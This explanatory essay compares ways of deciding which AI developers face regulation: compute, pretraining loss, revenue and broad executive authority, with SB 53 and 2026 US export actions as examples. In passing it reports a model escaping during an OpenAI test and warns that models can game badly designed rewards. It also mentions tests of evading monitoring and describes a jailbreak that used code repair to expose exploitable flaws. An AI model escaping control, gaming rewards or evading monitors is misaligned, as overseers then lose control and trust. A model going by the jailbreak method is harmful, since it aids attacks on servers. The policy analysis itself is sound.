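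The main objection to basing rules on tested abilities instead is that developers can test for an ability only once a model has it. By then, someone could steal the weights, or the model could escape during the test, as one did at OpenAI. Tests also can't prove that a model lacks an ability, as Rost pointed out. And regulators would still have to decide whose models to test, because nobody will examine every model that students train.

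OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that developers could check earlier: pretraining loss, the error measured in the OpenAI figures. He suggested that companies agree not to cross certain loss limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss tracks capability more closely than compute does because it reflects better algorithms as well as more operations.

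Kaplan replied that loss misses too much. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he compared OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of a broad capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which was considerably more capable. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after the loss is measured. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss might push companies to do more reinforcement learning, and that badly designed rewards can teach models to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal. SB 53 avoids that loophole because its compute total includes reinforcement learning.

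Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability scores after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. He would also have developers wait before using a new model internally to build the next one. Together, these measures would give a fuller picture than any single number. But the plan is for companies that have already agreed to take part, while a law has to specify which companies are required to take part.

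### Duties based on the size of the company

Legislators can also use revenue or spending to decide which companies a rule covers. Accountants already audit these figures, and a company with high revenue is still covered if better algorithms reduce the compute it needs. SB 53 uses revenue alongside compute. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require only companies with very large revenues and AI spending to get licences.

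The main objection to revenue and spending tests is that a company's finances can be a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A revenue test would miss a well-funded company that hasn't sold anything yet, though a spending test would probably catch it. Revenue tests can also take effect late. Under SB 53, a developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. A large company might also have duties for a model that is well behind the frontier, unless the law also includes a test based on the model itself.

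The revenue threshold is also easier to bargain over. California's legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition, and nobody seems to have argued that companies between those figures were safe. The change spared smaller developers, a legitimate aim that has more to do with the cost of compliance than with risk.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using compute as a first filter to identify which models need closer examination, then testing those models to determine what precautions they need. SB 53 partly follows this approach, using compute and revenue to determine which developers must have a safety plan and requiring the plan to explain how the developer will identify dangerous capabilities.

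A compute threshold can be a poor measure of danger and still be useful as a first filter if better tests follow it. This defense is weaker when the threshold misses dangerous models, because nobody then examines them closely. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers train 200 large models a year and ten of them are dangerous. A low threshold covers 60 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, and a high threshold covers 15, including four. If basic tests cost $1 million a model, the low threshold costs $45 million more and catches five more dangerous models, at $9 million each, which would be cheap if even one of them could cause a disaster.

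The filter argument therefore supports a low threshold with light initial duties. California chose a high threshold, which made sense when legislators expected every leading model to exceed it. The EU's is lower and fits the argument better, but the EU's duties are heavier and apply as soon as a model reaches the threshold, unless the developer persuades the Commission that they should not.

Compute thresholds also need regular changes. Letting officials make those changes quickly helps the thresholds keep up with the technology but makes them easier to abuse. thezvi describes a complaint that officials could move the FRONTIER Act's thresholds and use them to stop developers from publishing model weights.

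### Export powers without a technical threshold

Legislators could drop thresholds, forbid developers from creating unreasonable risks, and let a regulator fill in the details. Such a rule could cover models that are cheap to train as well as expensive ones. But a company may not know what the rule requires until an official decides. The US government's actions in 2026 are an example of very broad authority used without published detailed rules.

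In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework", under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Just Security notes that the order created no licensing requirement and relied on no law that would allow one. But on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, and restored them on 1 July.

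The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to thezvi in *AI #173*, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to fix some code. Fable refused to hack a server but would repair security flaws, and someone who saw the repair could work out the flaw and exploit it. He adds that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were still on the market, could easily find the same flaws. Repairing software and attacking it require much the same knowledge, so officials were asking Anthropic to separate two uses that are very hard to tell apart.

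OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, initially only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, argued that the voluntary programme had become compulsory approval in practice. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy".

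The episode does show the advantages of broad authority. Officials acted against particular models within days of the order, without having to show how many operations had been used to train them. They could have stopped a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations just as easily. Under SB 53, California could not have ordered either model off the market, whatever its size.

The government never publicly explained why it stopped Fable but not similar models, and nobody has shown that 19 days without Fable prevented an attack. Other developers couldn't learn much from the case, except perhaps that they should talk to the White House before a release. A compute threshold may cover the wrong models, but a company can at least calculate whether its model exceeds the threshold.

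General rules don't have to be secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new reactor rules also leave a lot to officials' judgement, but anyone can read them. The administration reportedly finished its AI framework in early August and kept it private, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework applies to "covered frontier models", so officials must have some way to decide which models count. In early November, The Information reported that they were still refusing to release information about the framework. A new developer with a strong model therefore couldn't look up whether the framework covered that model.
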